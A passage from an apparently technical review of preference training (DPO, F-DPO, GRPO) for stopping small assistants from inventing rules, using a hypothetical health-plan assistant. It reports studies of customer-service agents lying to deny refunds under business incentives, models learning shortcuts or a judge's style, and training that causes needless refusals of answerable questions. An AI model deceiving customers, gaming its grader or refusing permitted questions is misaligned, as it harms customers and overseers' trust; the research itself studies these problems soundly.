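The combination clearly works better than either stage alone, but "never" is too strong. Language models give every text some probability above zero, so the penalty is large but finite. The smaller model also improved from 34.7 to 22.6 percent with DPO alone, presumably because DPO can make a bad answer less likely even if it can't teach the model the good one. In another counterexample, Razin and colleagues trained their models on refusals written by various other models, and the chosen answers gained probability and the refusal rates did not collapse. The claim is best read as a warning about answers very unlike the model's own. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument for another image-reading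 model.

The warning matters for models that never abstain, such as Kotichitturu's. Sampling from such a model would produce no abstentions to use as chosen answers, and DPO might struggle to teach it to abstain. A few examples of abstention, like the 100 that Lewis and colleagues added to their training set, could make abstaining likely enough for DPO to reinforce. Rafailov and colleagues had already made a similar recommendation to fine-tune on the chosen answers first if the pairs came from another model.

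OPA-DPO also made the models more cautious. The smaller model's descriptions covered 47.9 percent of the objects they should have mentioned, down from 51.6 percent. The equivalent in a plan assistant would be leaving out real benefits.

### TrueBrief

Lakara and colleagues tested injected errors in small models. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to summarise articles faithfully.

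The chosen answer in each pair was a correct reference summary. To make the rejected answer, a program found the names, dates and other specific details in that summary, and a language model replaced them with similar but false ones. Llama-3.1-8B then paraphrased one or more sentences and added details that the article did not support. In the Cedar example, the replacement step would change 20 visits to 30, and the paraphrasing step would add a referral.

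GPT-4o split each finished summary into single statements and checked them against the article. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that the article supports. The "balanced" score averages faithfulness with a rating for completeness.

| Parameters | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Balanced: fine-tuning | Balanced: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
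| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

DPO did better than fine-tuning in the two smallest models, but the advantage disappeared at 3 billion parameters. Even the largest gain, 0.04, is uncertain, because it is no bigger than the standard deviation of the smallest model's DPO score. The larger models also had little room to improve, because more than 90% of their statements were already supported.

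The amount of injected error seemed to matter. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, changing only the specific details gave a score of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 without injected errors. Paraphrasing one sentence as well raised the score to 0.77, but paraphrasing at least half of the summary brought it back down to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that heavy rewriting changes the style, so the model learns to imitate the style of the chosen summaries instead of their accuracy. They also tried pairing each chosen summary with three rejected ones, but none of these versions scored higher than using one. With a standard deviation of 0.04, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

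For Cedar, TrueBrief is more relevant to reading accurately than to abstaining. Summarising an article never requires answering a question that the article leaves open, so TrueBrief's training pairs contain nothing like the dermatologist question.

### F-DPO

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) designed F-DPO to stop DPO from reinforcing confident falsehoods that people or judge models have preferred. They started from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs on general topics, and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$). They also had a language model write copies of correct answers with two or three errors in each.

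F-DPO then makes two changes. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It also subtracts a fixed amount from the margin whenever the two labels differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin before multiplying by $\beta$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, which was 100 in the main experiments. After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if the labels match. When $\Delta h$ is 0, the loss is the same as in plain DPO. Of the 45,000 training pairs, 20,000 had different labels, 15,000 had two factual answers and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

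In the Cedar example, $m$ reached 8 and the strength of the push fell to $0.31\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 100 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ would be −9.2 and the push would stay close to its full strength, $\beta$. Training would keep separating the two answers until $m$ approached 100. Chaduvula and colleagues probably saw similar results for penalties between 50 and 100 because the push can't exceed $\beta$. Such a large penalty also largely removes the fading that Rafailov and colleagues considered important, and it keeps suppressing answers that are already very unlikely, which the gate of Mouiche and Bahi is meant to prevent.

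Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models and tested them on Skywork questions kept out of the training set. The table gives the share of answers that counted as hallucinated.

| Model | Untrained | Plain DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
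| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Plain DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the concern about confident falsehoods. F-DPO beat plain DPO in every model, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. Most of the benefit came from the penalty. In Qwen3-8B, the rate under plain DPO was 30.2 percent. Swapping alone lowered it to 28.0 percent, the penalty alone to 15.0 percent, and the two together to 8.4 percent.

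The drop in the hallucination rate from 42.4 to 8.4 percent may partly reflect the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results. It scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. It received only the question and the answer, with instructions not to be a harsh critic. Its scores did correlate well with human ratings on a sample (0.8).

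The improvement also didn't carry over to AlpacaEval, another set of general questions, where Qwen3-8B's rate rose from only 1.7 percent before training to 3.0 percent after F-DPO. Before training, the model also scored far lower for helpfulness on the Skywork questions (4.76 out of 10) than on AlpacaEval (8.21). Something about the Skywork test may therefore have made it give poor answers in general, and part of the gain on Skywork may come from fixing that.

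Using F-DPO unchanged could train Cedar's assistant to invent rules. F-DPO used GPT-4o-mini to label answers, with instructions to mark vague answers and those with missing facts as hallucinated, but gave it no documents to check. GPT-4o-mini could well label "The plan document does not say" as hallucinated and accept the 90-day referral as plausible. F-DPO would then swap the pair, making the invented rule the preferred answer. To prevent this, Cedar would have to give the judge the plan document and instruct it to treat admitting a gap as correct when the document has one.

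### Shortcuts

A model can reduce the loss by learning any difference between chosen and rejected answers, even one unrelated to the truth, such as length. Suppose every chosen answer has 10 tokens and every rejected one has 100. If training lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.1, each chosen answer's log-probability would fall by 1 and each rejected answer's by 10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin would be 0.9 and the loss 0.341, lower than in the Cedar example, even though the model had learned nothing about rules.

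A model that merely learns to prefer short answers can also appear to improve in a test. Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to score higher for faithfulness because they contain fewer statements that could be wrong, so the researchers added completeness to the score.

Tone is another shortcut. If every invented rule in the pairs sounds confident and every correct answer sounds cautious, the assistant may learn to hedge invented rules rather than stop inventing them, as in "I believe you may need a referral, but please check." When the training is about abstention, the most likely shortcut is blanket refusal. If every chosen answer says the document doesn't cover the question, the model can satisfy every pair by always saying so, even when the document does have the answer, such as how many physical-therapy visits the plan covers.

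Pairs that pull in opposite directions can block these shortcuts.

| Question | Chosen | Rejected | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I need a referral to see a dermatologist? | "The plan document does not say." | "Yes, and it's valid for 90 days." | Answering every question |
| How many physical-therapy visits do I get? | "20 a year." | "The plan document does not say." | Blanket refusal |
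| What does a specialist visit cost? | "A specialist visit costs $40." | "A specialist visit costs $30." | Judging by length or tone |
| Is a routine visit outside the network covered? | "No, only emergencies are." | "I'm not certain, but it may be covered." | Preferring cautious wording |
| Is emergency care outside the network covered? | "Yes. The plan covers out-of-network care in emergencies." | "No." | Preferring short answers |

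An assistant that always claimed the document didn't cover the question would give the preferred answer in the referral pair but not in the physical-therapy pair. Cedar would need many pairs of each kind, with varied wording, because a model could memorise five pairs.

If the chosen and rejected answers differ only in "$40" and "$30", they may be similar enough that training makes the chosen one less likely. Lakara and colleagues recommend keeping the rejected answer close to the chosen one in style, while Razin and colleagues recommend making the two clearly distinct. These recommendations are partly compatible, since answers can match in length and tone while one states a rule and the other admits a gap. For altered amounts, where the answers have to be nearly identical, Cedar could add the likelihood term so that "$40" doesn't become less likely along with "$30".

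## What preference training achieved in small models and narrow domains

Few experiments have tested preference training on small models in narrow domains, and the one closest to Cedar's problem is also one of the smallest. prajwal55, in *slm-125m-dpo*, describes using DPO to teach a legal and financial model to decline when a passage doesn't contain the answer. (prajwal55 is the developer's account name.)

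### Teaching a tiny model to decline

The model has 126 million parameters and answers questions about passages from American court decisions and company filings. Its supervised fine-tuning included 8,000 questions with answers but no examples of declining to answer. According to prajwal55's model card for that version, about 60 percent of its answers to 1,003 answerable questions were substantially correct and about 10 percent were clearly wrong. It never declined to answer any of the 121 other questions, whose passages didn't contain the answer.

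The 1,210 preference pairs were meant to teach the model to decline when the passage doesn't support an answer, and otherwise to make only claims that can be traced to the passage. prajwal55 trained copies of the model on these pairs with three values of β, the DPO setting that controls how close a model stays to its starting point. prajwal55 also trained a copy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a reward model scores the answers the model writes during training.

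| Training | Declined, answer missing | Declined, answer present | Token F1 | Numeric fidelity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0% | 0% | 0.590 | 98.1% | 0 |
| DPO, β = 0.1, one pass | 60.3% | 26.3% | 0.456 | 99.2% | 0.316 |
| DPO, β = 0.1, two passes | 66.1% | 34.7% | 0.400 | 99.2% | 0.679 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0.585 | 98.8% | 0.023 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.592 | 99.0% | 0.017 |
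| PPO | 0% | 0% | 0.563 | 93.5% | 0.063 |

Token F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer, with 1 for a perfect match. Numeric fidelity measures how faithfully the answers reproduce the passage's numbers. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

One pass through the pairs with β at 0.1 raised abstention on the unanswerable questions from 0 to 60.3 percent (73 of 121). The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 51 to 69 percent. But the model also declined 26.3 percent of the questions that the passage answered, which prajwal55 calls "not an acceptable operating point".

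If Cedar's assistant changed in the same way and 10 of every 100 questions had no answer in the plan document, the training would prevent about 6 invented answers and cause about 24 false abstentions. Cedar would benefit only if it considered an invented rule about four times as harmful as a false abstention. The actual harm from the false abstentions would be somewhat lower, because some of the 24 would replace wrong answers.

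The fall in token F1 seems to come mostly from the false abstentions. If an abstention scores about 0, the model's remaining answers must have averaged about 0.62, slightly above the original 0.590. But exact matches fell from 11.4 to 6.6 percent, which is more than the abstentions would cause if they were spread evenly over the questions.

A second training pass made the model decline both kinds of question more often, but the gap between the two rates shrank from 34 to 31 percentage points, so the model was no better at telling them apart. prajwal55 therefore published the version trained for one pass.

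The experiment lacks an important comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same refusals. prajwal55 points out that the original fine-tuning could not have taught the model to decline because the data contained no refusals, but fine-tuning data can include them. In *slm125m-instruct*, nitin1pawar reports on a similar legal and financial model with 126 million parameters, whose 10,000 fine-tuning examples included 2,511 with no answer in the passage. Without any preference training, it declined 91.0 percent of unanswerable questions and 15.3 percent of answerable ones. The model from AnandHaridas1980, which also learned from such examples, declined 80 percent of unanswerable questions and 2.5 percent of answerable ones. These figures don't show which method is better, because the three developers used different data and tests. They do suggest that Cedar should try ordinary fine-tuning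 with examples of abstention before DPO.

### Why the higher settings of β did nothing

The earlier Cedar pair suggests why the model never declined with β at 0.3 or 0.5. The invented referral starts with a log-probability 15 higher than the admission that the document doesn't contain the answer. When training has closed this gap, the margin is 1.5 with β at 0.1, 4.5 at 0.3 and 7.5 at 0.5. The push on the two answers has by then fallen to 36, 2 and 0.1 percent of its initial strength, respectively. With a high β, training almost stops before the admission becomes the more likely answer.

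These numbers are only illustrative, because prajwal55 doesn't report the refusals' starting probabilities. In the TrueBrief experiments, β hardly mattered, perhaps because those models could already write summaries much like the chosen ones.

### The claim of a threshold

prajwal55 concludes that abstention has a threshold in drift, since no version with a drift below about 0.06 ever declined. The results are compatible with a threshold, but they don't establish one. No version has a drift between 0.063 and 0.316, and abstention could have risen steadily across that fivefold gap. The value of 0.063 also comes from PPO, which was moving the model in a different direction. Among the DPO versions alone, the gap runs from 0.023 to 0.316.

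The test could make a gradual change look sudden. The model always wrote its most likely next token, so it would not refuse until a refusal became the most likely way to begin its answer. The probability of refusing might rise smoothly from 0.01 percent to 40 percent without producing any refusals in the test.

Saving several versions of the model during the first pass and recording the probability of a refusal in each would show whether there is a real jump. This should be cheap for such a small model, since its supervised fine-tuning took 3.1 minutes and cost $0.21.

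### Learning refusals the model never wrote

PPO failed for a simpler reason. It reinforces only what the model samples, and the starting model rarely or never refused unanswerable questions. In *slm-125m-ppo*, prajwal55 reports sampling 4,000 answers to such questions and finding no refusals, so the true refusal rate was probably below 0.075 percent.

The reward model gave refusals written by a teacher model a median score of 9.6, while 99 percent of the small model's own answers scored below 4.0, so the reward model was not at fault. During PPO the average reward still rose to 3.6 times its initial value, as the small model learned to give higher-scoring answers. But its numeric fidelity, which measures how accurately it copies amounts and deadlines, fell from 98.1 to 93.5 percent. If Cedar had tracked only the reward, it would have concluded that the training was working.

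DPO succeeded with the teacher's refusals, although Yang and colleagues argue that it can't teach an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability. This result is easier to reconcile with their argument if "almost no probability" is a matter of degree. If a model refuses once in 10,000 answers, its refusals together have a log-probability of about −9, whereas a long answer rewritten by an expert might start at −200. Refusals are also short and similar, so many training pairs can raise the probability of the same few opening words. Expert rewrites vary from question to question, and each contains many words to which the model gives low probability. The failures at higher β fit a weaker version of the argument, that an unlikely answer is hard to learn when training keeps the model close to the reference model.

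prajwal55's model had no refusals of its own to learn from, and training it on another writer's may have contributed to the false abstentions. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on unsafe requests, using refusals written either by people or by the model itself. The fine-tuned model assigned very low probability to the human refusals, and training towards them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other abilities. Training on its own refusals taught it to refuse without these side effects.

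The choice of pairs is another possible cause, because neither of prajwal55's two aims penalises a needless refusal. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a competition entry that used pairs in which "I don't know" is the better answer when the system can't answer a question correctly, and the worse one when it can. Repeating prajwal55's experiment with such pairs would show how much of the 26.3 percent they can prevent.

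These results come from one experiment with one tiny model and 121 unanswerable questions. prajwal55 limits the claims about DPO and PPO to cases of "a target behaviour with a zero base rate".

### Training customer-service agents towards honesty

A larger model gave a less dramatic result. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* includes training experiments on Llama-3.1-8B using KnownLieBench, the test in which customer-service agents know what a customer is owed but have a business reason to deny it.

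The researchers trained some copies of the model towards honesty and others towards the company's interest, with three methods:

- **Best-of-N fine-tuning** samples several conversations, keeps those with the best reward and trains the model to reproduce them.
- **DPO** pairs conversations with better and worse rewards.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** is a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to one prompt against each other.

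They also tried two kinds of reward. An outcome reward depended only on how the conversation ended. In a refund case, training towards honesty rewarded the agent for granting the refund the customer was owed, and training towards the company's interest rewarded it for withholding the refund. The other reward came from the judge model GPT-5.1, which labelled whether a conversation contained a false claim.

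The table shows how training changed the share of conversations with at least one false claim. The test used new cases, and the agents' instructions still included the business incentive. Changes are in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Reward | Rate before | Method | Towards honesty | Towards the company's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 51% | Best-of-N fine-tuning | −11 [−18, −3] | +1 [−8, +9] |
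| Outcome | 51% | DPO | −5 [−14, +2] | 0 [−8, +8] |
| Judge's labels | 47% | Best-of-N fine-tuning | −2 [−11, +6] | +5 [−4, +13] |
| Judge's labels | 47% | DPO | −1 [−10, +7] | +8 [−1, +15] |
| Outcome | 51% | GRPO | −2 [−10, +6] | +2 [−6, +10] |

Only best-of-N fine-tuning with the outcome reward clearly reduced the share of conversations with false claims, from 51 to 40 percent. With the same reward, DPO reduced it by an estimated 5 points, but the interval includes no change. The intervals for the two methods overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO is worse.

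DPO may have had too little training. The researchers didn't tune the settings, and its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was a twentieth of the one for fine-tuning. GRPO ran for only 50 steps. The successful result could be due to chance, because even if no training works, ten intervals like these have roughly a 40 percent chance of including at least one that excludes zero. Still, an effect of 11 points is large enough to take seriously.

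Selecting training conversations by the judge's labels worked less well than selecting them by outcome, even though the labels target false claims directly. One possible reason is that selecting by outcome removed more of the bad conversations. The judge passed 70 percent of the starting model's conversations, but only 49 percent ended with the customer getting what they were owed.

None of the methods clearly made the agents less honest when the reward favoured the company. This is only mildly reassuring, because the result for DPO and the judge's labels is compatible with an increase of 15 points in false claims.

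Training also changed how often false claims succeeded. A claim succeeded if the customer didn't notice it was false and, in most service areas, didn't get what was owed. The researchers measured this for fine-tuning and DPO in separate conversations without the business incentive. After DPO towards honesty with the outcome reward, the success rate fell from 48 to 16 percent, a drop of 32 points (interval 10 to 54). After fine-tuning with the judge's labels, it rose from 41 percent to 76 percent in the honesty version and 77 percent in the company version. The researchers attribute the rise to the training conversations because it was nearly the same in both versions. The intervals are wide because few of these conversations contained a false claim. Still, an insurer that tracked only the number of false claims would miss such a change.

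The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model that made false claims in 21 percent of conversations before training. Fine-tuning towards honesty lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and DPO lowered it by 4, but both intervals ranged from a drop of almost 20 points to a rise of more than 10.

### Medical question answering

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medical model with only 100 million parameters separately on three collections of medical questions. They then ran DPO with the correct option as the chosen answer and each incorrect option as a rejected one. The clearest gain from DPO was in a metric that patients would not see.

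DPO widened the average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect options from 0.10 to 0.54, so the correct option went from about 1.1 to about 1.7 times as likely as an incorrect one. Average accuracy over four tests rose only from 37.0 to 38.4 percent. The gap can widen without changing any answers, because it also grows on questions the model already gets right and on questions where a wrong option is still more likely than the correct one.

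The most relevant of the four tests for Cedar is PubMedQA, which supplies a research abstract with each question. Accuracy there rose only from 57.9 to 58.2 percent. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO in models this size sharpens distinctions a model can already make but doesn't supply missing knowledge. The results fit that conclusion, but the model chose every answer from a list and couldn't invent one, so the experiment can't show whether DPO makes invention rarer.

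DPO helped more in two larger models. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and DPO on Llama3-8B and the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-Instruct-v2. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after adding DPO. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

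| Task | Training examples | Llama3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a urinary infection by a stated criterion (F1) | 300 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Answer open medical exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarise a hospital discharge note (rating out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Decide who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
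| Decide whether a message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

(The article gives two values for Mistral's fine-tuned score on choosing who should answer.)

The exam questions provide the strongest evidence for DPO. Physicians graded the answers, and both models scored 7 or 8 points higher after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. The summary ratings are weaker evidence because GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and also graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to write in GPT-4's style.

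The infection task most resembles applying a plan's rules. A case counted as an infection only if the patient had both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms, much as Cedar covers a visit outside the network only if it is an emergency. Fine-tuning on 300 examples was enough to teach this criterion, and DPO added nothing. Savage suggests that examples of wrong answers help with subtler judgments but aren't needed for simple criteria. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time. None of the study's tasks measured invented statements, and a model can reach a wrong diagnosis through faulty reasoning without making up facts about the patient.

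DPO can also badly damage one part of an answer while the average score barely changes. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained a medical model on more than 8,000 treatment records. Average accuracy on three multiple-category decisions was 76.7 percent with supervised fine-tuning alone and 76.0 percent with DPO. But the share of initial diagnoses that exactly matched the doctors' fell from 16.1 to 4.6 percent, and the share that partially matched fell from 87.5 to 41.3 percent.

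The initial diagnosis is free text, like most of what a plan assistant writes. Liu, Long and colleagues suspect that noisy or ambiguous training signals caused the drop. Another possible cause is that DPO can lower the probability of chosen answers, but testing this would require the probabilities of the chosen diagnoses before and after training.

Doctors also rated hallucinations in 100 cases, but only for the fine-tuned model (18.6 percent) and a version trained with GRPO (15.0 percent), so the study can't show whether DPO made hallucination more or less common.

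Preference training for a narrow domain doesn't always use pairs from that domain. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues built a three-billion-parameter model for diagnosing faults in cars and finished its training with DPO on a public collection of general preferences. The final model answered 45.3 percent of 876 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 36.5 percent for the standard chat version of Llama of the same size. The difference also reflects extra pretraining and fine-tuning on car repair, so it is weak evidence of what DPO contributed. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat the DPO stage with automotive pairs.

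### Handling complaints

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to respond to dissatisfied customers of airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. They first fine-tuned it on 5,125 examples from conversations generated by larger models. For DPO, the fine-tuned model wrote five replies at each selected point in a conversation, and the researchers picked 1,018 pairs of replies by hand. Both replies in each pair came from the model itself, which avoids the problem of chosen replies it would never write.

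GPT-5 rated the resulting conversations with simulated customers on three aspects of fairness: how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the remedy was appropriate.

| Measure | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the customer (1–5) | 2.85 | 3.39 | 3.69 |
| Process (1–5) | 2.76 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Remedy (1–5) | 3.23 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
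| Customer gave up | 21.4% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| Average goodwill payment offered | $86.25 | $51.05 | $44.59 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised the average of the three ratings from 2.95 to 3.47. DPO then raised the average to 3.58, slightly above the 3.44 for GPT-5 acting as the agent. DPO improved the rating for treatment of the customer the most and slightly lowered the rating for the remedy.

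These ratings don't measure how often the agent invented rules, and they could even improve as it invented more. The scenarios don't include the companies' full policy manuals, and the simulated customers treat any clear promise as binding. An agent that invented an entitlement, such as a refund within 90 days, might therefore satisfy the customer and earn a better rating. The lower goodwill payments suggest that the trained agent didn't rely on generosity, but it may still have made false statements about deadlines or procedures.

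In a much smaller run, a developer trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 34 pairs and kept six for evaluation. By the third pass, the model ranked every pair correctly. A judge model then compared its answers to 20 new questions with those of a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The judge preferred the supervised-only version seven times and the DPO version four times, with nine ties. Twenty questions are too few to show that DPO did harm, but the results give no sign that learning to rank the pairs improved the model's answers.

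### No separate count of invented rules

No published study appears to label invented policies as a separate type of error and count them before and after DPO. F-DPO and TrueBrief counted false or unsupported statements in general. The table shows whether the other experiments' measures would detect an assistant inventing Cedar's 90-day referral.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Would the invented referral count? |
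|---|---|---|
| prajwal55 | Answers and refusals when the passage lacks the answer | Yes, as a failure to decline |
| KnownLieBench training | Conversations with a false claim | Yes, together with every other false claim |
| Rahman and colleagues | Correct multiple-choice options | No |
| Savage | Correct diagnoses and decisions, ratings of summaries | No, except perhaps through a lower summary rating |
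| Liu, Long and colleagues | Agreement with doctors' records | Only as a mismatch |
| Ng and colleagues | Fairness ratings and customers' reactions | Probably not |

The closest evidence is from KnownLieBench, which compared the types of false claim, including false company policies, before and after training. The breakdown hardly changed, and false policies, pressure and omissions remained the main tactics. But the comparison covers two fine-tuned versions, one trained towards honesty and one towards the company's interest, and neither was trained with DPO.

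The breakdown also gives only the share of false claims that involve an invented policy, not how many invented policies customers encounter. If fine-tuning towards honesty left that share unchanged while false claims became rarer, invented policies presumably became rarer at about the same rate. The charging-station case is consistent with this, since after the fine-tuning the agent refunded the customer's card instead of inventing the store-credit rule.

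Classifying the DPO versions' false claims in the same way would provide the missing count for one small model. That count would cover only agents with a reason to deceive, so Cedar would also need a test in which the assistant has no such reason and the plan document doesn't address the question.

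## Rewarding and penalising individual claims with reinforcement learning

A preference pair marks one whole answer as better than another, however many claims each contains. Cedar could instead collect several answers to each question from its assistant, check every claim, and use the results to score each answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to do this, and nobody has to write the answers in advance.

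### One step of GRPO

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

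Suppose Cedar's assistant answers the dermatologist question eight times. Two answers admit that the plan document doesn't mention referrals and get a reward of 1. Six invent a referral and get 0. The average is 0.25, so the advantage is 0.75 for each admission and −0.25 for each invention. The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

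This gives 1.73 and −0.58. Some researchers leave out the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely differ.

Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast. GRPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved a set fraction away from its value when the model wrote the answer. Many versions also penalise drift from a frozen reference model, which serves a similar purpose to β in DPO.

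### What GRPO and DPO can penalise

DPO can penalise only the rejected answers in its dataset, so it can miss a 60-day referral that replaces the 90-day one. Under GRPO, the next group of answers would include the 60-day referral, and the checker could mark it down. Collecting new pairs after each round of DPO reduces this difference.

On the other hand, GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes, whereas DPO can use one from an expert.

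Neither method normally penalises an individual sentence, even when the checker examines individual claims. If an answer gives the correct $40 fee and an invented referral, a negative advantage lowers the probability of both. Over many samples, the fee also appears in good answers, so the increases and decreases in its probability should largely cancel out, while the decreases for the referral add up. FactAlign comes closer to penalising single claims because it also labels each sentence as desirable or undesirable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce FactAlign and four other training methods.

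### A reward for supported claims

Stoianov and colleagues used GRPO to train the final version of their bonus-scheme agent. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, which is not a small model, and the work covers only one company's referral programme.

They trained on 4,270 past conversations, half of which required a search of the knowledge base. The agent could look up the customer's records as they had been at the time. It wrote eight responses to each conversation, and over 40 training steps GPT-5.5 judged about 82,000 responses. The final reward was

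$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2\,p\,q\big) \times w_{\text{rule}} \times w_{\text{traj}}$$

- $p$ is precision, which measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer.
- $c$ is coverage, which measures how much of the human operator's reply the answer includes. Only operator claims that the agent's own sources support count. Coverage is also capped if the answer misses the customer's need.
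- $q$ is the share of the necessary knowledge-base sections that the agent opened.
- $w_{\text{rule}}$ starts at 1 and falls as low as 0.4 for broken response rules and other recurring mistakes.
- $w_{\text{traj}}$ reduces the reward for overlong or badly formatted output.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning on the operators' replies, this reward gives the agent no credit for repeating their unsupported claims.

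The core of the reward is $p(0.3 + 0.7c)$. Suppose a Cedar member asks what a specialist visit costs and how many physical-therapy visits the plan covers. The staff member's reply contained two supported claims, $40 and 20 visits. The table shows the scores for two possible answers, assuming the assistant looked up both rules. The last column shows F1, an average of precision and coverage that Stoianov and colleagues used in earlier versions.

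| Answer | $p$ | $c$ | Core | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It costs $40, and you get 20 visits a year. You need a referral, valid for 90 days." | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "It costs $40." | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

F1 treats the answers as equally good, while the new core prefers the incomplete one to the one with two inventions. The preference is weak, though. If the first answer invented only the referral and not its expiry date, precision would be two thirds and the core score 0.67, slightly above the incomplete answer. (In the actual training, the judge estimated precision and coverage by comparing the eight responses instead of counting claims like this.)

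The reward also has to give the agent some credit for abstaining. Stoianov and colleagues cap precision at 0.6 for replies without factual claims, so that the agent can't get full marks by saying nothing. But when it honestly declines a request it can't answer, they usually set coverage to at least 0.5. With precision at 0.6 and coverage at 0.5, the core score is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. An answer consisting only of an invented rule has a precision of 0 and scores 0.

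### What each part of the reward did

Stoianov and colleagues trained separate versions of the agent with different rewards and tested them on the same 500 difficult conversations.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Intent match | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| GRPO, coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
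| GRPO, precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| GRPO, F1 | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| F1 with search bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| F1 with search bonus and rule penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| New core with search bonus and rule penalty | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding coverage alone left the agent hallucinating more than before training, because the reward did not penalise invented rules. Rewarding precision alone made its replies short and evasive, and they often missed what the customer needed. Including unverified operator claims in coverage raised the hallucination rate under F1 from 32.5 to 39.1 percent.

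The claim scores account for only part of the final result. Changing the core lowered the hallucination rate by 4.9 percentage points, while introducing the rule penalty had lowered it by 9.5. Stoianov and colleagues then replaced that general penalty with ten specific checks derived from experts' comments on 674 answers. One check looked for misleading explanations of late bonuses. Replacing the penalty lowered the rate by another 4.2 points and raised intent match by 10. The rate also counts broken response rules, so some of the improvement reflects better compliance rather than fewer invented facts.

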